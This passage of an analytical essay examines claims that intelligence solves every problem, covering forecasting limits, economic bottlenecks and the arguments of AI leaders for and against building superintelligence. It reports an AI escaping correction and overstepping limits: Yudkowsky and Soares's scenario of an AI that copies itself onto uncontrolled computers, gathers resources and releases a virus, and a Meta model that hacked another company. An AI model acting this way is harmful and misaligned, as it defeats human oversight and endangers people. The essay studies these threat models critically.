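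If that account of Einstein is right, it is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. One person found a theory that nobody else had, with hardly any new data, so what had been missing was thinking. But thinking had also led Einstein to predict in 1911 that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by only about half as much as it does. He corrected this with the full theory in 1915, and astronomers settled which figure was right by photographing an eclipse in 1919. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, made the same point about AI in Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026), a Greek report on AI in physics. She said that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not be the one that describes nature.

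### How far ahead anyone can see

Sometimes even good data and the right theory are not enough. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Call the time in which an error becomes about 2.7 times as large the error-growth time. If a forecaster starts with an error *e* and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, the forecast stays useful for

ln(*E*/*e*) error-growth times

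where ln is the natural logarithm. Measuring a thousand times more accurately makes *e* a thousand times smaller, and this adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, error-growth times. The last column of the table shows the gain in a system where errors double every day.

| Measurements more accurate by a factor of | Extra error-growth times | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10 |
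| 1 million | 13.8 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 30 |

Each tenfold improvement adds the same 3.3 days and is usually harder to get than the last. Laplace's imagined intelligence avoided this problem only because he assumed it had perfect data.

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the table suggests. Small whirls of air change faster than large ones, so each further gain in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated in 1969 that forecasts could reach a few weeks ahead at most, however fine the measurements. His limit may be too low. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used hindsight to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and found that GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, could then make skilful predictions more than 30 days ahead. But real forecasters don't have hindsight, and AI weather models may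 underestimate how fast the smallest errors grow.

How much chaos limits prediction depends on how quickly errors grow. The astronomer Jacques Laskar showed that a 15-metre error in the Earth's position today grows to only 150 metres in ten million years, which is too slow to interfere with planning a trip to Mars. In 100 million years, however, the error grows to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

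People can also control things that they can't predict. Someone with a good heating system doesn't need to know next month's temperature to keep a house warm. In the early 1980s NASA engineers were able to send a space probe to a comet with very little fuel, partly because a probe's path near the Earth and Moon is chaotic, so small pushes can change it a lot. A superintelligence might be very good at this kind of steering, but it would have to keep measuring and correcting, so it would need sensors and engines in the right places.

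### The slowest step

Most projects combine thinking with something else, such as building, testing or getting permission. Suppose a workshop spends half its time designing products and half making them. If its designers become *T* times as fast and its makers *P* times as fast, its output will be

2 ÷ (1/*T* + 1/*P*)

times what it was. This is the harmonic mean of the two speeds.

| Speed of designing | Speed of making | Output |
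|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Just under 2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

If designing a product takes half the time and making it takes the other half, unlimited thinking can at most double output, because making the product takes as long as ever. The limit is higher where thinking is a larger share of the work. Instant design would multiply output by 10 if designing had taken 90 percent of the time, and by 100 if it had taken 99 percent. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so by the same arithmetic unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out how very cheap software would change the way people do everything else.

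Economists call the slow steps weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) put them at the centre of a model of the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. How much they limit output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The workshop has an elasticity of one half. If it were 0.8, unlimited thinking would multiply the workshop's output by 16, and at 1 or above there would be no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti have historical evidence that the elasticity is well below 1, but AI may combine with other work differently from earlier machines.

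They also tried to work out how much past growth came from automation, using ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic". They calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth. On these figures, most of the gain came from giving machines jobs that people used to do, and fairly little from making machines better at jobs they already did.

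In one forecast, AI continues the historical pattern and economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, and growth explodes until incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. Weak links delay that explosion for decades but don't prevent it, because machines eventually take over the last of them.

Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely about how much weak links limit growth. For example, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider, whereas Bayesian Investor, writing from the optimists' side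 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent because the blogger thinks machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner.

The bottlenecks that limit AI's benefits may do less to limit its harms. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, someone can do great damage by breaking just one. A company needs a good idea, a laboratory, patients and a regulator's approval to cure a disease, but a hacker may only have to disable a hospital's computers to stop it from working. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against the claim that intelligence can solve every problem than against the claim that it is the source of all power, at least when that means the power to destroy.

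### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the better lists of these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposes thinking about intelligence as economists think about labour or land, and asking how much a little more of it would add. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he writes. The table gives his five limits, with an example of each and how he thinks intelligence could help.

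| Limit | Example | How intelligence might help |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Find laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements | Get a bigger accelerator built sooner |
| Complexity and chaos | Three bodies orbiting one another | Hardly at all, in general |
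| Human rules and habits | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Design better trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many of the other limits eventually, and to do so quickly in biology. He thinks most progress there comes from a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques, and that enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. One reason is that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that some discoveries came much later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

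In 1987, biologists had seen only some odd repeated stretches of DNA, now called CRISPR. Nobody could tell that the repeats were part of an immune system until researchers found that the DNA between them matched the DNA of viruses. Finding those matches required large databases of virus genes, which took years to build. A cleverer biologist might have saved some of the 25 years it took to turn CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, but probably not all of them.

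One participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, thinks he concedes too much. The participant argues that AI could put more thought into a single bottleneck than our whole civilisation has ever spent on any subject, so nobody can be confident that there is no way round it. This argument is stronger for clinical trials, which people designed and could redesign, than for the speed of light. Even if nobody can rule out a way round a bottleneck, it doesn't follow that there is one.

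François Chollet's doubt is more fundamental, because he thinks intelligence itself may have an upper limit. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he calls it a "conversion ratio", which fits his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Such a ratio can't rise for ever, so he compares improving it to making a ball rounder.

A guessing game shows how intelligence can help enormously up to a point and then hardly at all. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,000, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. A small child who asks about one number at a time will need about 500 questions on average. An adult who halves the range each time will need about ten. No mind could do noticeably better, because ten questions can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities.

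Yudkowsky relies on the same mathematics, since his one-bit limit makes ten questions the best possible. The two men disagree about how close people already are to the best possible performance. Chess supports Yudkowsky, because computers now almost always beat the world champion, even though grandmasters had studied the game for centuries. An ordinary ten-year-old already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, which supports Chollet. Noah Smith suspects that a lot of everyday judgement is more like noughts and crosses. He writes that Terence Tao, perhaps the greatest living mathematician, seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but like a fairly smart normal person when he talks about where to have lunch.

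Chollet grants that the cleverest people haven't quite reached the limit of intelligence and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. He says people can get most of these from notebooks and computers, but this underrates speed. If two players each need ten questions, the one who asks them in a millisecond will beat the one who takes a minute, and speed may be all that counts in a contest for power.

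### What happened in 2026

Mathematics requires almost nothing except thinking, and AI has transformed it. One of the feats Yudkowsky imagined in 2007 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He released it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that year, according to Noahpinion, an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Some physicists expect AI to transform their field soon. The astrophysicist Janna Levin told the New York Times that she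 is hurrying to finish her research before an AI does, and Newpost reports that she avoided giving details in case someone typed them into a chatbot.

AI has also improved very quickly at paid work that people do on a computer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). People who thought AI couldn't do such work because it takes more than cleverness were wrong about a good deal of it.

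The whole economy has changed much less. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a yearly rise in output per hour that was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Smith notes that there are slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade ago. The same may be true of science. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

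This is what the workshop formula predicts when designing gets faster and making doesn't. But a growing backlog is not necessarily a bad sign. A scientist with time for five experiments is better off choosing from fifty ideas than from ten, if she or the AI can tell which are most promising.

Forecasting is a purer test of whether people are already near a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue that AI's effects will come slowly, because many steps lie between a more capable system and a changed society. But they also made a bolder prediction, that AI would not be able to forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove.

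Forecasters are often graded by the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50 percent for every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25, and so would a superintelligence that knew no more about each toss. If a kind of event happens nine times in ten, a person who always says 70 percent will average 0.13, while one who always says 90 percent will average 0.09, the best anyone can do without further information. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the best human forecasters are already close to this kind of limit.

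In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported how people and AI had scored on hundreds of forecasting questions, where a lower score is better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Based on how fast models had been improving, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026, or possibly as late as January 2028. A tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not clearly outperform people. If models catch up and then stop improving, that would be good evidence for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy.

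Even then the ceiling might not be permanent, because what counts as chance here depends on what the forecaster knows, as with Laplace's urns. An AI that read every local newspaper in a country might know more about its next election than any team of people could.

### Three routes to large gains

Smith takes Chollet's conjecture seriously but still expects AI to make people much richer. None of his three reasons requires machines to be much smarter than people.

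The first is copying. The number of human minds depends on how many children people have, and birth rates are falling, but a company can add artificial minds by building another data centre. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in the middle of any city. In the workshop, more designers don't help if the makers can't keep up. Smith's answer is that robots, which better batteries have made more practical, would speed up the making too.

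The second is the practical know-how spread across a company's staff. Smith's examples are Zeiss's mirrors and the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Chinese companies refine them more cheaply than anyone else because their workers have spent four decades collecting small tricks. If an American refinery recorded everything its workers and machines did, an AI could suggest hundreds of small changes. Many would fail, and the refinery would keep the rest. This could greatly shorten the forty years of learning, but the refinery would still need trial and error on real ore.

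In his third and most interesting route, Smith suggests that some parts of the world follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp but not chaotic. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules to explain how people talk, with little success, and then language models learned to talk without anyone finding those rules. Economies, turbulent air or hot plasma might be similar. If so, Smith writes, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computers can come close to what AI can do, because people have to compress an idea into words before they can share it.

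A good example from biology is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which in 2020 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists had been trying to solve it for fifty years. Nobody has reduced AlphaFold's method to a rule that a student could learn. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein shapes that biologists had worked out by experiment, often spending months on a single protein. Language models had even more examples, since people had been writing for thousands of years. Nobody has a hundred thousand revolutions or financial crises to learn from, so if politics follows cloud laws, an AI may have trouble finding them.

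### Telling a delay from a ceiling

Slow results so far don't show that there is a limit. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories didn't see large gains from electricity until the 1920s. At first their owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more once they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building to suit the work. Someone looking at the figures in 1900 could easily have concluded that electricity made little difference.

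Until a long delay ends, no one can tell it from a ceiling by looking at total output, for much the same reason that Condorcet's record of past progress couldn't show whether progress would go on forever. Places where people have already removed the other obstacles are more useful evidence.

| Where to look | If there is only a delay | If thinking has reached a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that have rebuilt their work around AI | They keep pulling ahead as models improve | They gain once, and better models add little |
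| Laboratories where robots do the experiments | Each new model needs fewer experiments to make a discovery | Experiments run faster, but a discovery takes as many as before |
| Forecasters who all have the same information | New models go on improving and leave the best human teams behind | New models all end up with about the same score as the best teams |

What thinking alone cannot supply may well differ by field. In medicine, a fairly clear measure is how often drugs fail in human trials. About nine in ten of the drugs that companies test on people never reach patients, usually because they don't work or aren't safe. If AI-designed drugs fail less often with each new generation of models, then thinking is replacing some of what doctors could previously learn only from trials. If nine in ten still fail however good the models get, the models probably lack knowledge of the human body that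 nobody has yet collected. Trials often take most of a decade, so the results for drugs that AI designed in 2026 will mostly arrive in the 2030s.

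## How the belief is used to argue for and against building superintelligence

OpenAI and Meta say they are building superintelligence. Their leaders and investors point mainly to its benefits, and many add that a rival would otherwise build it first. Their fiercest opponents think a superintelligence would kill everyone. Both sides assume that intelligence solves problems or brings power, but some of their arguments depend on a much stronger form of that belief than others.

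### "Solve everything else"

The best-known slogan of this kind is DeepMind's two-step plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, Demis Hassabis recalls pitching the company to investors this way in 2010 and says "people were quite confused." The date rests on his memory, but the slogan was in print by 2015, when IBTimes UK reported a talk in which he compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme. Unlike Apollo, which had one definite goal, solving "everything else" has no clear point of completion.

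Hassabis says that by the second step he originally meant answering the big questions in science, such as the nature of time. He now describes it as "much broader than just science and medicine".

Spelled out, the argument from benefit runs like this:

1. Disease, poverty and other great misfortunes persist mainly because nobody has worked out how to end them.
2. A superintelligence could work out far more than people can.
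3. Once someone has worked out a solution, people will be able to carry it out.
4. A superintelligence would therefore end these misfortunes, and every year of delay prolongs them.

The first premise includes a version of the solution claim, that intelligence is the main factor. The third premise, which people seldom state, makes intelligence sufficient.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, comes close to stating the belief in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he calls AI "a universal problem solver". He lists problems that technology has already dealt with, including darkness (electric light), pandemics (vaccines) and starvation (the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding wheat and rice to poor countries from the 1960s). Electric light did deal with darkness. The Green Revolution saved a great many people from hunger, but more than 600 million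 still went hungry in 2024, even though the world grew enough food to feed them.

Andreessen says only that technology can solve every "material" problem, and he insists that "we are not Utopians". He also accepts Hayek's argument against central planning, which fits awkwardly with the idea that the world is getting a universal problem solver. He could reply that AI would work inside markets and not replace them.

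Andreessen claims that slowing AI down is "a form of murder", because people will die whom AI could have saved. If AI would save ten million lives a year, a year's delay would mean ten million preventable deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so if the delay also reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 820, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused. His conclusion therefore depends on the danger being tiny, or on delay doing little or nothing to reduce it. He doesn't argue for either, and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise people. A more capable AI would probably also be more dangerous, so he can't strengthen his case just by promising that AI will save more lives.

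### What Altman puts in brackets

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised in his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" that people would one day fix the climate, settle space and discover all of physics. Siegler, who quotes the passage, drily calls these "modest goals". But Altman also said that progress would be incremental and would take abundant energy as well as intelligence.

Altman put the idea more compactly the next year in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". The condition about governance matters a great deal, because bad government has kept North Korea far poorer than South Korea. Data centres don't produce good governance, and the people who benefit from bad governance will resist advice on improving it.

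Altman ends by saying that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is within reach. The phrase goes back to 1954, when Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people's children would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. People still pay for electricity, and Andreessen blames excessive caution about nuclear power. If he is right, politics held back an existing technical solution for decades, which weakens the case for expecting technical solutions to be enough.

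Belief in unlimited returns also helps justify the enormous sums that AI companies spend. In his post "Three Observations", Altman (2025) says that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it, so each further step costs many times as much as the last. He also says that the value of each step is "super-exponential". The table shows why he needs this second claim by comparing three ways the value might grow if each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before.

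| Total spending | Intelligence | Value if each step adds 10 | Value if each step multiplies by 10 | Value if the multiplier also grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 40 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

If each step adds the same value, investors lose money from the second row of the table onwards. If each step multiplies the value by ten, they only break even. They have a reason to keep increasing their spending only if the value grows super-exponentially, as in the last column. Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, but he gives no figures for the value. If François Chollet is right that intelligence has a ceiling, even the assumption that each step adds the same value is too optimistic in the long run.

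In September 2025 Altman wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors, AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer, or could work out how to tutor every student on Earth. Without enough computers, he said, people would have to choose between the two. He presents a shortage of computing as the only obstacle to curing cancer, although "maybe" is a large qualification.

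### Amodei's falling confidence

Dario Amodei is more careful, and his promises are more useful because his confidence varies by field. He asks readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then considers physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and the meaning of work.

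In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, including preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also hopes that poor countries might grow by 20 percent a year, which would make them about six times as rich in a decade. He is less confident of this, partly because of corruption, and he doubts that an AI could plan an economy from the centre. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace unless people work to make it do so.

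He is less confident about problems that depend more on what other people want. This is roughly what one would expect if intelligence were the main factor in biology but not in politics. So the essay states the claim that intelligence is the answer to every problem less strongly than its reputation suggests.

The development of COVID-19 vaccines suggests that the promised health gains require more than faster design. Moderna's scientists designed its vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months. Amodei could fairly reply that vaccines usually take most of a decade, so the same case shows how much faster trials can go when governments are frightened enough to pay for speed.

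He also mentions his own conflict of interest. He writes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book" (promoting your own investments).

### Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyers

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether superintelligence empowers people or replaces them. His fuller statement, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), promises everyone an agent that works day and night on their health, finances and relationships, and a tutor with a PhD in every subject. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this to happen much sooner. He writes that superintelligence can invent an "unlimited" number of valuable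 things for a person.

Yet Zuckerberg rejects the claim that intelligence can solve every problem when people's interests conflict. He says that no technology can satisfy everyone's opposing interests and values at once, so a single superintelligence could not be good to everybody. He wants to give everyone their own superintelligence so that people can keep one another in check.

Zuckerberg illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. That is plausible for a tenant who currently can't afford any lawyer. But he also plans to auction extra computing power. If more computing power makes a better lawyer, a landlord can still buy a better one than the tenant can. If it doesn't, superintelligent lawyers will soon stop improving, which would help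 the tenant but contradict the expectation of unlimited gains.

The statement came out days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

### The argument from rivalry

Someone who doubts all these promises may still want to build superintelligence before an enemy does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument goes roughly as follows:

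1. AI will soon take over AI research, and an intelligence explosion like the one Good described will follow.
2. A country that has superintelligence even a year or two before its rivals will gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
3. That country will be able to control its superintelligence.
4. It would be far worse for China's government to have this advantage than for America and its allies to have it.
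5. The United States must therefore get there first.

The second premise contains the power claim. Aschenbrenner compares the advantage superintelligence would give to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were decades ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost fewer than 400 soldiers in the whole conflict. But it also had more than half a million troops in the region and the use of Saudi ports and airfields. The United States beat Iraq's army again in 2003, in about three weeks, and then spent years failing to bring the country under control.

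The atomic bomb is a closer comparison. The United States was the only country that had it from 1945 until August 1949. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, though the United States got it to lift the blockade by flying in supplies. A monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history did not give the United States anything like decisive power, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because it did not want to use them. Aschenbrenner can reply that an atomic bomb can't design a better bomb, while a superintelligence could keep extending its owner's lead. That difference is real, but his argument then relies heavily on the first premise and on factories being able to build whatever the superintelligence designs.

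Amodei defends a milder version. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips, and then share the benefits with countries that join. Hassabis runs one of the main competing AI companies, but he worries about a "race to the bottom" between them.

Zuckerberg uses the argument too, writing that delaying American models by even a month could endanger America's lead. But he also writes that competitors copy AI innovations within months, and a lead that short may not last long enough to turn into factories and armies. He sees one exception, which is that an AI that improved itself might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same computers. With 1 percent of the world's computing power, it would then have slightly more intelligence than everyone else combined had with the other 99 percent.

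Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and others to build so many computers that most of them can work for ordinary people. By his own arithmetic, that isn't enough unless the new methods spread quickly, because otherwise 99 percent of the computers would be slightly outmatched. He also treats computing as if it were power, but an AI with more computing than everyone else combined would not have more soldiers, farms or votes just because of that.

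Anthony Aguirre disputes the argument's third premise. He agrees that superintelligence would bring enormous power but expects the machine to keep that power. Whether a country should race depends on who is right. The table shows how one country would rank the possible outcomes.

| | Both countries hold back | Only we build it | Only they build it | Both build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder keeps control | Second best | Best | Worst | Third best |
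| Nobody can control it | Best | Disaster | Disaster | Disaster |

If the builder keeps control, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build, although both would prefer that neither did. If nobody can control a superintelligence, neither country gains by building one, so two governments that both believed Aguirre could stop racing even if they distrusted each other. But real governments will be unsure, and one that put the chance of disaster at 5 percent might well race anyway.

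Aguirre also responded to Zuckerberg's statement. Chan and Ortutay report that he called for a pause and for AI tools that people can control.

### The argument from danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reach it in five steps:

1. Developers train AI models instead of writing them line by line, so they can't choose exactly what a model will want.
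2. A superintelligence built this way would almost certainly want things that have little to do with human welfare.
3. It would get more of what it wanted by taking the Earth's resources and by removing the people who might stop it.
4. It would succeed if it tried.
5. Nobody should therefore build one.

For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none. An AI might similarly end up wanting something only loosely connected to what its developers rewarded. This is good evidence that training can go wrong, but weaker evidence that the result would almost certainly be fatal, because AI developers can test a model, see what went wrong and train it again, which evolution never did. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a weak model don't show how a much stronger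 one will behave once it can escape correction.

The fourth step contains the claim about power. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as skill at predicting and steering the world, which is already close to a definition of power. They also compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them without knowing which moves it will make.

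The chess comparison is good partly because players can change the starting position. Stockfish could start without a knight, and probably without a queen, and still beat an ordinary player. If it had only a king, it could not beat anyone, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Skill can make up for a large shortage of pieces but not a total one, so judging the fourth step requires asking how many resources an AI would start with.

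In the main scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable copies itself onto computers its makers don't control, gets money and human helpers, and eventually releases a virus that causes cancer. People then give AI more and more resources in the hope of a cure. Many of these steps could fail, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration rather than a forecast.

The people who argue for superintelligence from its benefits also propose to give AI the means to act that intelligence alone doesn't provide. Zuckerberg wants billions of people to trust agents with their money and private lives. Altman imagines robots that mine, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots. Such robots would remove much of the delay between an AI's ideas and their results, and also one of the best reasons for thinking that a hostile AI would still need people. In *The Dream of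 a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it clearly won't be.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, under which countries would monitor even fairly small collections of advanced chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes on data centres that break the rules. They too look to greater intelligence for the answer, and suggest using the time to make people more intelligent so that they might find a safe way forward.

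### How strong a belief each argument needs

The claims in these arguments depend on very different forms of the belief. The middle column of the table classifies these forms by the four rungs of the ladder: intelligence helps, is the main factor, is sufficient, or has no ceiling.

| Claim | Form of the belief it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help to cure some diseases | Intelligence helps | Laboratories, trials and money |
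| AI will end most disease in about a decade | It is the main factor in medicine | Much faster trials, and treatments that reach patients |
| AI will solve every problem | It is sufficient and has no ceiling | Nothing, by definition |
| Ever-larger spending on AI will keep paying off | Its value has no ceiling | Customers who can pay |
| The first country with superintelligence will dominate | It is the main factor in war and wealth | A lasting lead, and control of the AI |
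| AI will contribute to a disaster that kills many people | Intelligence helps | A harmful goal or user, and access to something dangerous |
| AI will kill everyone | It is close to sufficient from wherever the AI starts | Goals that conflict with human survival, and defences that fail |

The most important difference between the two arguments is that a machine would need less power to cause a disaster than to solve every problem. Proof that intelligence has a limit, or that it can't replace missing data, would refute the promise of a universal problem solver but wouldn't remove the danger. In 2021 criminals used one stolen password to get into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel for the US East Coast. The hackers had very little power over the United States, but the company shut the pipeline for several days and petrol stations across several states ran out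 of fuel.

Someone can accept that AI could help cause a disaster without believing Yudkowsky and Soares about human extinction, which would be far worse. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that certainty isn't necessary, because even a 1 percent chance of killing 8.2 billion people is as bad, on average, as 82 million deaths. That reply is reasonable if the 1 percent comes from evidence, but the same calculation with a made-up probability can justify forbidding almost anything.

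The hardest position to defend is that AI will soon cure nearly every disease but could never be very dangerous. Anything that helps an AI overcome the obstacles to a cure, such as control of laboratories or governments' trust in it, would also help it do harm, and harm usually requires less. People who hold this position need a separate reason to think that the AI's goals will match theirs and that nobody will misuse it.

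### Waiting for a general solution

Some critics object to waiting for AI to solve problems more than to AI itself. They worry that people who expect a general solution will put less effort into the political remedies already available. The historian Stevens (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, grants that AI has remarkable potential in many fields but calls imagining it as the key to all of humanity's problems "magical thinking".

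In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve climate change than hold it back to save energy. But people already know how to make electricity from sunlight and wind, often more cheaply than from coal. Much of the remaining work is building power lines, persuading neighbours to accept them and deciding who pays. AI might help with all three, but governments can start on them without it.

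It is harder to show that the belief has diverted much effort. Most of the money investors put into AI would not otherwise have gone to power lines or mosquito nets. The objection is stronger against politicians, who can use a future invention as an excuse to put off an unpopular tax.

Defenders can also point to what AI has already done. Hassabis says that DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins and released them for free, and that about three million researchers use the results. Nobody had to choose between AlphaFold and a political remedy. DeepMind picked the problem because it had a clear goal and a public database of known shapes, and because solving it would help solve many others.

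AlphaFold is good evidence that AI is useful, but it does little to support the case for superintelligence, because it can't plan, persuade anyone or run a company. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with generality and autonomy, and that people can get most of the benefits from tools that lack at least one of the three. If he is right, every success like AlphaFold makes superintelligence less necessary. Hassabis would presumably answer that there are too many important questions to build a separate tool for each one.

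### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's position departs from the belief. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, now runs Microsoft's AI division. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* quotes him: "humans matter more than AI". He wants to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, starting with companions, medical assistants and scientific tools, and says Microsoft will reject talk of a race. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists the risks the company tracks, including loss of control, in which people could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

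In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Microsoft's code orders a more intelligent system to give up when a less intelligent person objects, which would make little sense if intelligence were the answer to every problem. The code implies that a solution can be worse than the problem if people lose control in getting it. But Microsoft hasn't given up the claim that intelligence is the source of all power, since it would hardly need such rules for a machine it expected to stay weak.

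Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that developers can write such a rule but don't know how to make a superintelligence want to follow it. Aschenbrenner's argument suggests a more ordinary difficulty, which is that a customer whose Microsoft model stops at a rule may switch to a competitor's model that gets round it. Microsoft will then have to decide how much business it is willing to lose.
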